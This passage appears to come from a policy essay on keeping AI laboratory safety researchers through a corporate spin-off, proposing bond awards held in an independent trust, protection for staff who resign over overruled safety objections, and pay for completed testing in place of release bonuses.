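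Some staff will leave however much they are paid. The economist J. Daniel Kim found in American census data that about 33% of employees whose start-ups were bought by larger companies left within a year, compared with 12% of similar people the buyers had hired in the usual way. A spin-off would be less disruptive, because employees would keep their colleagues and their work. But like the employees Kim studied, they would not have chosen their new employer, and AI researchers have unusually good offers elsewhere. Those with the most vested wealth could also afford to stop working.

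Company A could replace each safety employee's $600,000 of unvested shares with government bonds of equal value, a quarter of which would vest each year. The value of the award would not depend on whether the laboratory released a model early or waited. For 400 safety employees, the total would be $240 million, or 0.06% of the laboratory's $400 billion value. The separation law could require Company A to put the bonds into an independent trust before the spin-off, so that neither company could later use them to keep anyone quiet.

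If safety researchers lost their bonds by resigning, they would have a reason to stay even after managers overruled them, but bonds they kept in full would not help retain them. The trust could continue the payments to someone who resigned after managers ignored a documented safety objection, and stop them for someone who left for a better job. An independent panel would have to judge the difficult cases.

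A rival could still offer $2 million in shares. The laboratory could respond with a larger cash award. A bonus for reaching the next release is the easiest way to keep a team together through a reorganisation, but the laboratory should avoid it. It could instead pay people for completing a year's testing, whether or not the model passes.
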